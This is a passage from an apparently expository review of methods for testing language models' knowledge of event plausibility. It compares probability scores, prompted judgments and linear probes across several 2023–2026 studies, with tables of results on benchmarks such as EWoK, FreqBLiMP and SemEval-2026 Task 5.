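Ivanova and colleagues built 4,374 items by filling in templates with names, objects and places. The items cover 11 areas of knowledge, including social and spatial relations. They tested 20 open models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, the newest from 2024, and collected ratings from people recruited online, who scored 95%. The best model was the tuned version of Falcon with 40 billion parameters, at 80%, and Llama 3 with 70 billion scored 78%. Phi-1, a small model, scored 52%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

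The models mostly found the same areas hard, and these were not always the areas that people found hard.

| Area | Average model | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | 86% | 95% | 100% |
| Social relations | 76% | 86% | 99% |
| Physical dynamics | 71% | 92% | 83% |
| Physical relations | 63% | 72% | 89% |
| Spatial relations | 62% | 75% | 96% |

People had little trouble with spatial relations, the hardest area for the models. People scored lowest on physical dynamics, which includes questions about whether an object is rolling or sliding. The small model Phi-1.5 scored higher than people in this area.

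The models also had more trouble with longer items. Their accuracy rose and fell with the accuracy of a crude baseline that only measures how closely the words of the context and target are associated, whereas people's accuracy did not. So the models are alike partly because they are sensitive to surface features, while people mostly are not. When Ivanova and colleagues accounted for these features, the area of knowledge still made a difference, so surface features alone can't explain the agreement.

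EWoK also shows that probability scores, which avoid the problem of wording a question, still depend on the wording of the test sentences. The researchers made five versions of the dataset with different names, objects and places, which should not affect the answers. Phi-2's accuracy ranged from 70% to 77% across the five, while people's varied by less than two points. Models whose scores differ by only a few points on one version might therefore rank in the opposite order on another.

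Newer models do worse than the 2023 models once a sentence has a context. *Unpredictable But Expected* (2026) applied two of Kauf and colleagues' measures to different sentences and to models that included the base versions of Llama 3.1 (eight billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (seven billion), both from 2024. With no context, every model gave the plausible sentence a higher probability than the implausible one in every pair. The models did much worse on context-dependent plausibility. A supporting context raised the probability of the odd sentence on 38% to 77% of items for Llama 3.1 and 54% to 85% for Qwen 2.5, compared with at least 92% for the 2023 models on the canary items.

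Much of this spread depended on the type of context, with an unusual protagonist raising the probability more often than an unrealistic scenario did. Judging by the fractions, the sets were probably small, perhaps 24 items of one type and 13 or 26 of the other, so the exact figures are uncertain. But a result as low as 38% means that the supporting context usually made the odd sentence less probable. The agreement between models in the earlier study may therefore be partly due to the items it used.

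### What instruction tuning does to the scores

Kauf and colleagues found no sign that instruction tuning brings a model's probabilities closer to people's expectations or reduces the effect of reporting bias. They had reason to think it might, because tuning trains a model towards responses that people want. In the nine comparisons in their first experiment (three models on three sets of pairs), the tuned version did worse in five, the same in three and better in one. Three differences were statistically significant: Mistral lost 9 points on the unlikely events, Falcon lost 3 on the impossible ones, and Mistral gained 2 on DTFit.

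Most of the loss came from active sentences. In a statistical model of accuracy on active and passive pairs, the base versions' advantage had a coefficient of 0.36 for active sentences, with an adjustment of −0.37 for passive ones. These nearly cancel, so tuning made almost no difference to accuracy on passive sentences. The researchers infer that tuning makes the probabilities more sensitive to superficial features of the text. If so, tuning affects the measuring method more than what the model has learned.

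Other tests mostly found small effects until 2026.

| Test | Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWoK | Falcon, 7 billion | 72.3% | 71.7% |
| EWoK | Falcon, 40 billion | 78.3% | 80.1% |
| EWoK | MPT, 30 billion | 75.7% | 77.1% |
| English grammar (BLiMP) | Llama 3 | 83.2% | 80.4% |
| English grammar (BLiMP) | Yi 1.5 | 86.8% | 85.3% |
| English grammar (BLiMP) | Qwen2 | 85.4% | 85.4% |

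Ivanova and colleagues conclude that tuning neither consistently raises nor consistently lowers a model's scores. *FreqBLiMP*, however, reports that its tuned models always did worse than the corresponding base models when scored by sentence probability. The tuned version of Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters averaged only 58.9%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, but reached 88.3% when asked a yes-or-no question about each sentence. Tuned versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with 70 billion or more parameters also did better when prompted.

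These pairs test grammar with rare words, so they may be an especially hard case for probabilities. A model that has learned to write in the common vocabulary of a helpful assistant could plausibly give any sentence with rare words a low probability, whether or not it is grammatical. Swapped event pairs might be less affected, because both sentences contain the same words. But the drop is large enough that testers can no longer assume tuning leaves a model's scores intact. One simple check is to score the impossible events first. If a large tuned model does poorly on pairs like the teacher and the laptop, which even GPT-2 mostly got right, the problem is probably the scores rather than the model's knowledge.

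### Statement ranking and the size of the model

Even if probability scores were consistent, they might not be more dependable than prompts. A measure that gave every model nearly the same result, whatever the model had learned, would be stable but not very useful. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026), Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues tested whether the scores improve as models do.

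The researchers used 88,910 multiple-choice questions from ten existing sets, covering school science, common sense, health and academic subjects. They compared two methods on each question. In the first, the model saw the question and all the options and had to reply with a letter. In the second, called statement ranking, the researchers turned each option into a declarative sentence and picked the one the model found most probable, as measured by perplexity. For example, the question "What type of water formation is formed by clouds?" became "The type of water formation formed by clouds is" followed by an option. The model processed each statement separately and never saw a question. With about five options per question, guessing would get roughly 20% right on either method.

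The 95 models all have public weights and range from 0.1 to 104 billion parameters. The two methods behaved very differently as size increased:

- Accuracy from statement ranking rose slowly and levelled off well below the best prompted results. Instruction tuning made little difference to it.
- Prompted accuracy started lower in small models but rose by a roughly constant amount each time the size multiplied by a given factor. It overtook statement ranking and went far beyond it.
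- Tuned models reached the crossover at a much smaller size than base models did.

The crossover also depended on the questions. Models had to be larger for prompting to do better on SciQ, a set of science questions, than they did on OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science. Statement ranking did unusually well on SciQ, at 65% to 85%.

Bondielli and colleagues read this as evidence that the two methods measure different things. In their view, statement ranking measures how a model spreads probability over the alternatives, while prompting also depends on the model's learned skill at turning those preferences into a choice. Tuning would then improve the skill and leave the preferences mostly unchanged. In support, they point out that a model's two most probable statements usually had almost the same perplexity. Such a small difference could be enough for a large model to choose between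 them when prompted, although a ranking by probability hardly shows it.

Their control experiment suggests that statement ranking improves slowly with model size because the model has no question in front of it and can't compare the options, not because the method uses probabilities. They gave 51 of the models the question and the full list of options, then scored the text of each option. This also measures probability, but it improved with size at a rate not significantly different from that of prompting.

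Results from *HEAD-QA v2* (2025), a test built from Spanish health exams, fit this explanation. Choosing answers by log-probability gave notably lower accuracy than prompting, and the researchers attribute part of the gap to scoring each option on its own. A model that sees all the options can eliminate the bad ones.

Surface errors may also limit how well statement ranking works, because the statements for one question contain different answers. When the top two statements are almost tied, a slightly more common word is enough to reverse their order. Bondielli and colleagues used a language model, gpt-oss-20b, to write the statements and checked a sample of 900 items. Two other models judged that 99% of the statements kept the original meaning, and a judge found the same sentence structure across the options in 95% of items. These checks don't cover how common the answers are. Bondielli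 and colleagues mention a correction like the one by Holtzman and colleagues as a possible refinement, and without it their plateau may be lower than it needs to be.

The experiment is also limited as evidence about plausibility. Exam questions ask for facts, and a good wrong answer sounds plausible. One of the ten sets, TruthfulQA, measures whether models repeat common human falsehoods, and a model can easily assign a higher probability to a false belief that many people write down than to the truth. Statement ranking could do badly on such questions even if it ranked the nanny pair correctly every time. The researchers excluded models built for reasoning and could not test closed models. The newest models on their list date from 2025.

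The pattern in tuned models carries over to event pairs. Song and colleagues found a similar crossover on English grammar, with prompts overtaking probabilities at about 70 billion parameters. Tuned Mistral, with only seven billion parameters, had already done better with prompts on unlikely events. EWoK seems to conflict with this, since probabilities did better than prompts for nearly all its models, including those with 70 billion parameters.

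Ivanova and colleagues wrote two prompts for EWoK and gave each model two solved examples. One prompt asks which of two contexts fits a target better, and the other asks for a rating from 1 to 5 of how much sense a context and target make together. Many models gave the same answer to every item. The scoring gives half credit for a tie, so a model that always answers "1" still scores 50%. Without credit for ties on the rating prompt, the best model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, fell to 59%, and MPT with seven billion fell to 2%. MPT scored 73% by probability, so its 2% reflects a failure to use the scale. Most of these models had no instruction tuning, and the researchers deliberately left out tuned models that need specially formatted requests. The result is good evidence about base models but little evidence about current chat models.

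### Prompted judgments from newer models

Most tests of plausibility on the leading models of 2025 and 2026 use prompts. One of the largest was Task 5 of SemEval-2026, part of an annual series of competitions in language processing. Competitors had to predict how plausible people would find a particular meaning of an ambiguous word in a short story, on a scale from 1 to 5. In one story, a man who has saved for an anniversary tells his girlfriend that he will give her a ring. People gave "a characteristic sound" the lowest rating as the meaning of "ring".

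The organisers compared each system's ratings with the average rating of at least five people, using a rank correlation, which measures how similarly the two order the items. The results below come from *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (Wu, Markchom and Liang, 2026) and *SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (Sumanathilaka, Micallef and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Team | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
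| GPT-4o | Wu and colleagues | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | Sumanathilaka and colleagues | 0.74–0.76 |
| GPT-5.2, detailed rules | Wu and colleagues | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.2, five solved examples | Wu and colleagues | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Sumanathilaka and colleagues | 0.64–0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Sumanathilaka and colleagues | 0.53–0.71 |
| Ministral 3, 8 billion parameters | Wu and colleagues | 0.47 |
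| Gemma, 4 billion parameters | Sumanathilaka and colleagues | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Wu and colleagues | 0.13 |
| Qwen, 4 billion parameters | Sumanathilaka and colleagues | 0.03 |

The table confirms that prompts are unreliable for small models. When prompted without extra training, Qwen had a correlation of 0.27 on the development questions and 0.03 on the final test, while Gemma's rose from 0.03 to 0.23.

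Prompting gives more consistent results with large models, but the choice of prompt still matters. Two teams using different prompts got nearly the same result from GPT-4o. However, GPT-5.2 improved by 0.08 when Wu and colleagues replaced solved examples with rules, such as giving a rating of 1 or 2 whenever the story's ending contradicts the proposed meaning. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dropped from 0.71 to 0.53 when Sumanathilaka and colleagues gave it more solved examples.

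Wu and colleagues conclude that prompt design matters more than model size. That seems right for the GPT models, which had similar results with the same prompt, but not for the whole table, where the same detailed rules gave 0.72 with GPT-5.2 and 0.13 with Llama 3.2. Neither team calculated probability scores, so we can't tell from the competition which method would have done better on any of these models. The competition's task also concerns the meaning of a word in a story, which is related to the plausibility of an event but not the same.

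Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026), in *STRIVE*, tested event plausibility directly. They had language models write sets of four sentences that differ only in who performs an action. In one set, the person catching a soccer ball with their hands on a soccer field is a goalie, a referee, a hockey player or a ballerina. These are meant to be, in order, clearly plausible, somewhat plausible, somewhat implausible and clearly implausible. Eight psycholinguistics students rated 120 of the sentences, and six models judged them too.

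GPT-5.1, set to high reasoning effort, agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with one another, with an average kappa of 0.530 between the model and a student and 0.529 between two students. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed a test of whether a model's agreement with people was at most slightly worse than people's agreement with each other. More reasoning generally helped the other models, but not enough for them to pass.

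This is a much stronger result for prompting than anything in the 2024 study, but it used a much more elaborate prompt. The instructions make the model find the best arguments for placing each event one level higher and one level lower before it decides. Baghel and colleagues refined the prompts after studying failures on three verbs. A plain question might have done worse, and a kappa of about 0.53 is only moderate agreement.

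Events in the middle of the scale also remained difficult to classify. The best model put only 57% of the somewhat implausible events in the right one of four categories, compared with 25% for guessing. People's ratings also varied most on these events. The model's difficulty resembles the trouble that probability scores have with unlikely events, although the two results aren't directly comparable. Changing the method doesn't remove the problem of judging events such as a hockey player catching a soccer ball, because people don't agree on the answer either.

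### Where the argument still holds

The argument is strongest for small models, particularly base models. They often can't follow a question about plausibility, and a prompt then measures little except that failure. In EWoK, probabilities showed large differences in knowledge between base models that gave almost everything the same rating when prompted. But in *FreqBLiMP*, a yes-or-no prompt did much better than sentence probability for several base models with 31 billion parameters or more, though it did worse for one with seven billion.

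Scores also suit some purposes better than prompts do, whatever the size of the model. A researcher can score one base model on the same pairs with the same rule throughout its training, including the early stages when no prompt would work. Scores are similarly useful for comparing how much dozens of open models learned from predicting text. These tests should use swapped pairs, or the same target after two contexts as in EWoK, because statement ranking reintroduces the wording differences that those designs remove.

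The argument no longer holds as a general rule for large instruction-tuned models. Their scores can fall sharply, as Gemma 4's did on grammar, and their prompted accuracy is often higher. To test how well such a model judges events, a tester should prompt it in more than one way and with the options in both orders. It is still unclear how the two methods compare on events in the newest models, because the 2026 studies with large models either scored grammar and exam statements or prompted for plausibility without calculating probability scores.

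Kauf and colleagues suggest a more modest use for scores, as a first estimate of whether it is worth designing a better prompt. In their results, Falcon and MPT failed every prompt but scored above 70% on the unlikely events, so a tester would have reason to suspect the prompts were at fault and try others. If the scores had also been at chance on swapped pairs, a better prompt would have been much less likely to help a model of that size. Low scores support that conclusion only when a model's scores are still reliable, because a large tuned model can score near chance on sentences that it judges correctly when asked.

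## When a probability score counts as evidence of knowledge

Someone who says that a model "knows" a nanny is more likely to tutor a boy than the reverse could mean at least four things:

- Ranking: the model gives "The nanny tutored the boy" a higher probability than the swapped sentence.
- Stable ranking: the model ranks the events this way however someone words them, for example in the passive or with "taught" for "tutored".
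- Internal information: something in the model's internal computation separates the plausible event from the implausible one, whether or not its output reflects this.
- Usable knowledge: the model can say which event is more plausible, or act on it, for example by questioning a report that a boy tutored a nanny.

Probability scores test whether a model ranks plausible events above implausible ones. Testing whether that ranking is stable requires scores for several wordings of each event. Testing whether the model can use what it knows requires a different method, because a model can rank sentences well and still fail to answer a question about them. A model calculates its probabilities from its internal states, so any information in the probabilities must also be in the states, but the states can contain information that the probabilities don't reflect.

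Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Training for Language Models*, similarly distinguish explicit from implicit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what a tester can quickly and reliably get from a model by sampling its answers to well-chosen prompts, while implicit knowledge is whatever an algorithm can work out from the model's probabilities. A model that ranks the nanny pair correctly therefore has implicit knowledge even if it can't answer a question about nannies. This definition of implicit knowledge suits base models, but it is permissive, since anything a clever algorithm can extract counts as the model's knowledge.

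Stable ranking is harder to achieve. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested how well ten models separate true statements from false ones after changes such as typos, "Yoda" word order, negation, and translation into French or Spanish. They measured separation as the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a set of simple statements in their original wording, Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96 by all three of their methods. Separation fell as the statements became less like ordinary text, even for exam questions that the model answered correctly. However, typos and Yoda word order are unusual, so the results are better evidence about strange text than about ordinary rewording, such as replacing "tutored" with "taught".

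### What a pass and a failure show

The strength of a test result as evidence depends on how likely the result would be if the model had learned which event is more plausible, and how likely it would be if the model hadn't. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the factor by which the result should multiply the odds that the model has learned this. The table uses invented probabilities for three kinds of sentence pair.

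| Kind of pair | Chance of passing if the model has learned it | Chance of passing if it hasn't | A pass multiplies the odds by | A failure multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface features favour neither sentence | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Surface features favour the plausible sentence | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Surface features favour the implausible sentence | 40% | 10% | 4 | 0.67 |

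A pass is weak evidence of knowledge when a shortcut, such as preferring words related to the topic, gives the same ranking. A model that has learned nothing about the event could usually pass by using the shortcut. Adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't help, because the same shortcut works on all of them.

A model's failure to score the plausible sentence higher is weak evidence that it lacks the relevant knowledge when word frequency, wording or relatedness favours the implausible sentence. For example, the models that Michaelov and colleagues tested usually failed when only the impossible word was related to the topic, but their results on other pairs showed that they had learned something about possibility.

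Hu and Levy caution that a model may fail a prompt and still have the knowledge being tested. This caution applies equally to probability scores, because a sentence's score reflects plausibility only if plausibility outweighs everything else that affects the probability. The instruction-tuned version of Mistral judged unlikely events better when prompted, so a tester using only scores would have underestimated it. Using only prompts would have led the tester to underestimate Falcon and MPT.

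Near-chance accuracy on several hundred swapped pairs is fairly strong evidence that a model can't rank sentences by plausibility, because both sentences in a pair contain the same words. It is weaker evidence that the model lacks the relevant information internally, since testing for that requires looking inside the model.

### Linear probes

A model represents each token as a list of numbers at every layer of its network. The largest version of BERT, for example, uses 1,024 numbers per token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict a property, such as plausibility, from these numbers:

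probability that the sentence is plausible = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b)

Here h₁ to hₙ are the numbers in the internal state, and w₁ to wₙ are weights that set how much each one counts. The constant b shifts the total, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights on labelled sentences, leave the language model unchanged, and test the probe on sentences it has not seen. They keep the probe simple so that it relies mostly on information the model has already computed.

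Kauf and colleagues trained a separate probe on each layer of the models in their 2023 study. They put the plausible and implausible versions of a sentence either both in training or both in testing, so that a probe was never tested on one version after learning the words of the other. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on people's average ratings, and its accuracy shows the best a probe could reasonably do.

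The probes distinguished plausible sentences from implausible ones in the middle and late layers. For impossible events, such as the laptop buying the teacher, the probes reached the level of the human ratings. For unlikely events, they rose above chance only in later layers and generally stayed below the human level, except in some middle layers of MPT. The gap between impossible and unlikely events therefore appears in the models' internal representations as well as in their scores.

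The probes transferred only partly to other kinds of sentence. A probe trained on impossible events did worse on unlikely ones, but a probe trained on unlikely events did about equally well on both. This fits the idea that impossible events offer an easy clue, such as a lifeless thing buying something, that doesn't help when both participants are people, like a nanny and a boy.

Probes trained only on active sentences did much worse on passive ones, and in early layers they fell below chance. A probe would behave like this if it had learned that a lifeless thing before the verb makes a sentence implausible, a rule that gives the wrong answer for "The laptop was bought by the teacher". Probes trained on both forms worked well on both. The models' states contain plausibility information that doesn't depend on the form of the sentence, but a probe may pick up a superficial clue instead if its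 training sentences allow it.

### Directions for possibility

In 2025, Lepori and colleagues separated categories of event using directions they call modal difference vectors, which are close to linear probes. They derived the directions from the sentences by Hu and colleagues and tested them on three other collections, which is a harder test than holding back some sentences from the same collection. Some of the new sentences described biologically impossible events, such as a person being born with wings, while the impossible events used to derive the directions broke physical laws.

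In the larger models, the modal difference vectors did at least as well as sentence probability, even on pairs with misleading related words. They also beat random directions and the directions along which the models' states vary most in ordinary text.

Lepori and colleagues also used the directions to predict how many people would call an event possible. The examples below come from Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters.

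| Someone is about to… | People who call it possible | Predicted from internal directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The comparison somewhat favours the internal directions, because the prediction could use three of them but only one sentence probability. The number of measurements can't fully explain the result, though, since three random directions also did worse than the modal difference vectors.

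### Grammar inside the model

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, tested whether a probe could separate grammar from the other influences on a sentence's probability. They took 50,000 sentences from books and an older collection of English text, and made a damaged copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a probe to tell the originals from the copies, using six base models with one to nine billion parameters.

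On grammar tests written by people, which contain subtler errors, the probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the average log-probability per token did. The English probe also worked in other languages. With the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, separation on Swedish sentences was 0.83 for the probe and 0.66 for probability. Probability was still more accurate on matched pairs in Dutch, at 86% against the probe's 84%.

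The result reversed on Kauf and colleagues' plausibility pairs, in which both sentences are grammatical. The probe did substantially worse than sentence probability on these pairs, and its scores correlated only weakly to moderately with the log-probabilities (0.09 to 0.47). The models therefore seem to represent grammaticality partly separately from plausibility, even though sentence probability reflects both.

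The grammar probe's poor results on plausibility don't show that the models lack knowledge of events, because the probe had learned to detect something else. A failed probe is no more conclusive evidence of missing knowledge than a failed prompt or probability comparison.

The advantage over probability on matched English pairs may also depend on the scoring rule. Wang and colleagues found that averaging log-probabilities worked better than summing them, but sums did clearly better in the earlier comparison on BLiMP. The result for unpaired sentences is more secure, because probability is known to work poorly on sentences without a counterpart.

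### Does the model use what a probe finds?

The main objection to probes is that they may detect information in a model's states that the model never uses. A researcher fits the weights of a plausibility probe to their own labels, and later layers of the model may not combine the same numbers in the same way.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a probe trained on correct answers may capture the researchers' labelling choices instead of the model's own representation. Such a probe must also put every statement into one of two classes, even claims about things that never appeared in the model's training text. Plausibility labels raise the same problem, because someone has to decide whether "The boy tutored the nanny" counts as implausible.

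*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) gives an example of information in a model that doesn't determine its answer. In models such as Llama 3.1 8B, one probe used the model's internal states to predict the correct option, and another used them to predict the option the model would choose. The two predictions often differed.

A stronger test is to change the internal state and see whether the output changes. Lepori and colleagues multiplied their directions by five and added them to the internal states of two small models as they continued 30 sentence openings. Without this addition, Gemma 2 continued "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon" and "bottle of milk". When pushed towards the impossible, it produced "song" and "snake". The unchanged models assigned lower probabilities to the continuations as the researchers pushed towards less conceivable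 events.

Lepori and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary. Some continuations didn't change as intended, and some were garbled. Steering a model strongly in any direction might damage its writing and so make the text more surprising, but the researchers compared the steered text only with unsteered text. Steering by the same amount in a random direction would show how much of the effect is specific to possibility.

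It is also worth checking how much a probe adds to the model's output probabilities. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from their premises. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%, but a probe on its internal states separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96.

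Most of this information was already in the output. The model gave "YES" a higher log-probability than "NO" in every case, but the gap was larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with a separation of 0.89. When the researchers subtracted from this gap a constant fitted on other arguments, accuracy rose to 81%. In an eight-billion-parameter model, the probe's separation was only 0.008 better than that of the answer probabilities.

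Comparing two sentence scores avoids this error because a constant bias affects both scores equally and cancels out. Judging one sentence at a time, with either a yes-or-no prompt or a probability cutoff, does not avoid it. Evidence that a model has hidden knowledge is therefore more convincing when the probe beats a comparison of probabilities, not just the model's final answer.

### Facts and hidden knowledge

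Researchers have compared probabilities, prompts and probes more directly on facts than on plausibility. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced a prompted measure called P(True). The model proposes an answer and is then asked whether that answer is true. The probability it gives to "True" is its estimate that the answer is right. In the larger models, these estimates were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format, meaning that answers with an estimate of 80% were right about 80% of the time. Estimates improved when the model could see several of its own sampled answers before judging one.

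Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used P(True) to look for hidden knowledge, which they define as knowledge that a model's internal states reveal better than its output probabilities do. They measure knowledge of a fact as:

knowledge = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

This formula works with any method that scores each answer. The researchers compared the probability of the answer given the question, that probability corrected for length, P(True), and a linear probe. They tested three instruction-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The candidate answers were 1,000 samples from the model, plus the correct answer if it was missing.

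One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table gives Gemma 2's scores.

| Answer | Correct? | Answer probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
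| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks all the pairs correctly, but it gives every answer a probability below 0.5. A probe can therefore rank answers perfectly without assigning a high probability to any of them.

The probe found more knowledge than the best of the other methods in every combination of model and question type, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) did better than answer probability throughout, so a model can be better at checking an answer than at producing it. On 7.2% of the questions, the model never answered correctly in 1,000 attempts and assigned the correct answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one.

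Gekhman and colleagues' definition requires the ranking to hold for every way of asking the question, but they tested only one wording per question because the experiment was already expensive. Their results therefore concern ranking and internal information, but don't show whether the ranking holds when the question is reworded. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers also gave only a small practical gain, raising accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%.

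Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. Their threshold correction can't explain the results for facts, however, because Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question without a threshold. More relevantly, Villuri and colleagues found that when models wrote their own conclusions, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe did. A probe for factual answers might also benefit from such features.

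Later studies found smaller gains from internal states, although they measured something different. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) predicted whether an answer was wrong, using output information with and without internal states. Adding internal states improved the separation of right and wrong answers by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model on multiple-choice questions, and by 0.004 or less on a task that was already nearly solved. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that internal states improved predictions of correctness over features of the prompt by at most about three percentage points, a gain within the noise. None of these studies includes models as large as those leading companies released in 2026.

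### Why plausibility may differ from facts

Results about facts don't automatically apply to plausibility. A model can learn that a nanny could plausibly tutor a boy from thousands of sentences about nannies, teachers and children, even if none of them describes that event. General knowledge of buses is less help in working out who makes the Volvo B58. A model has to learn an obscure fact like that from a few passages in its training text, so it may store the fact weakly and rarely produce it.

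Gekhman and colleagues sampled their wrong answers from the model, so their test contains the errors that the model is likely to make. For example, "BMW" is a wrong but sensible guess for a question that mentions "B58". A model could therefore judge plausibility well and still rank a wrong answer above the correct one.

Truth also depends on the world more directly than plausibility does. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* points out that correctness is a relation between a model's output and the world, and that the model need not represent this relation. Plausibility is closer to what a base model learns in pretraining, because people mostly write about events that make sense, even if they over-report unusual ones. Hidden knowledge might therefore be a smaller problem for plausibility, but the misleading pairs in the study by Lepori and colleagues show that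 it can occur there too.

Finally, a factual question usually has a right answer, whereas plausibility comes in degrees and people disagree about it. Researchers can train a probe for facts on an encyclopedia, but they need human judgments to train one for plausibility.

The experiment by Villuri and colleagues shows how easily plausibility can be mistaken for validity. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96 when the premises were included. It still scored 0.82 without them, because some invalid conclusions were less plausible sentences. When the invalid conclusion was a grammatical sentence with two participants swapped, the probe scored 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them.

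### What a convincing claim needs

A convincing claim that a model knows which events are more plausible needs four kinds of evidence. Controlled pairs rule out frequency, length and relatedness as explanations. Several wordings of each event show whether the ranking is stable. A second method with different weaknesses, such as a prompt or a probe, helps show whether a result comes from the model or from the measurement. A human baseline shows whether the intended answers are right and how much room for improvement there is.

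The second method can also use probabilities. Hongler and colleagues describe one that compares the same statement in two contexts:

log P(statement | "The following statement is true:") − log P(statement | "The following statement is false:")

As in EWoK, the effect of the statement's own wording largely cancels out. One suggested way to reduce the effect of the introductory phrase is to average over paraphrases of it. A tester could replace "true" and "false" with "plausible" and "implausible", although the introductory phrase may have little effect on a small model's scores.

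On unlikely events, the base MPT model with 30 billion parameters ranked 84% of the 129 active EventsAdapt pairs correctly. This result is a good case for examining whether the model knows which of two possible events is more plausible.

The pairs are well controlled and simpler baselines do poorly on them, so word association is an unlikely explanation for the model's score. But its 84% accuracy may include lucky guesses. If the model knew some answers and guessed the rest, it would have to know about 68% to score 84%, since half of the remaining 32% would be right by luck. The same calculation gives 90% for people, who scored 95%. Real models don't divide pairs so neatly into known and guessed, but by this estimate the model trails people by about 22 points, twice the 11-point gap in accuracy.

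The evidence on wording is mixed. Most models handled passives well, but the weak correlations for near-synonyms don't show how often the ranking itself changes. Because 82 of the 129 items have a partner with similar words, a tester could check this directly by counting how often MPT ranks both partners correctly, in both the active and the passive.

The published errors hint at what this would show. Of the 19 pairs that most models got wrong, six form three sets of partners. For example, most models failed on both "The genius shocked the cousin" and "The prodigy surprised the relative". Errors that persist when the words change are unlikely to come from one rare word. But people had only weak preferences on these six pairs, so the errors may reflect the items more than the models.

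Probes on certain middle layers of MPT separated plausible from unlikely events about as well as the classifier trained on human ratings, and better than probes on its late layers. MPT's sentence probabilities may therefore understate the information in its internal states. But no one has shown that MPT uses this information. The seven-billion-parameter version performed at chance on every prompt in the 2024 study, and there is no matching test of the larger version.

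The human baseline also rules out one excuse, since ambiguous items explain only some of the models' errors.

In most of these pairs, MPT's sentence probabilities reflect who usually does what to whom, and word association alone doesn't explain this. They do so less reliably than people's judgments, though MPT's internal states probably contain more of this information than its scores show. It would take further tests to determine whether its rankings would stay the same after ordinary rewording, and whether it could state or act on what it has learned.
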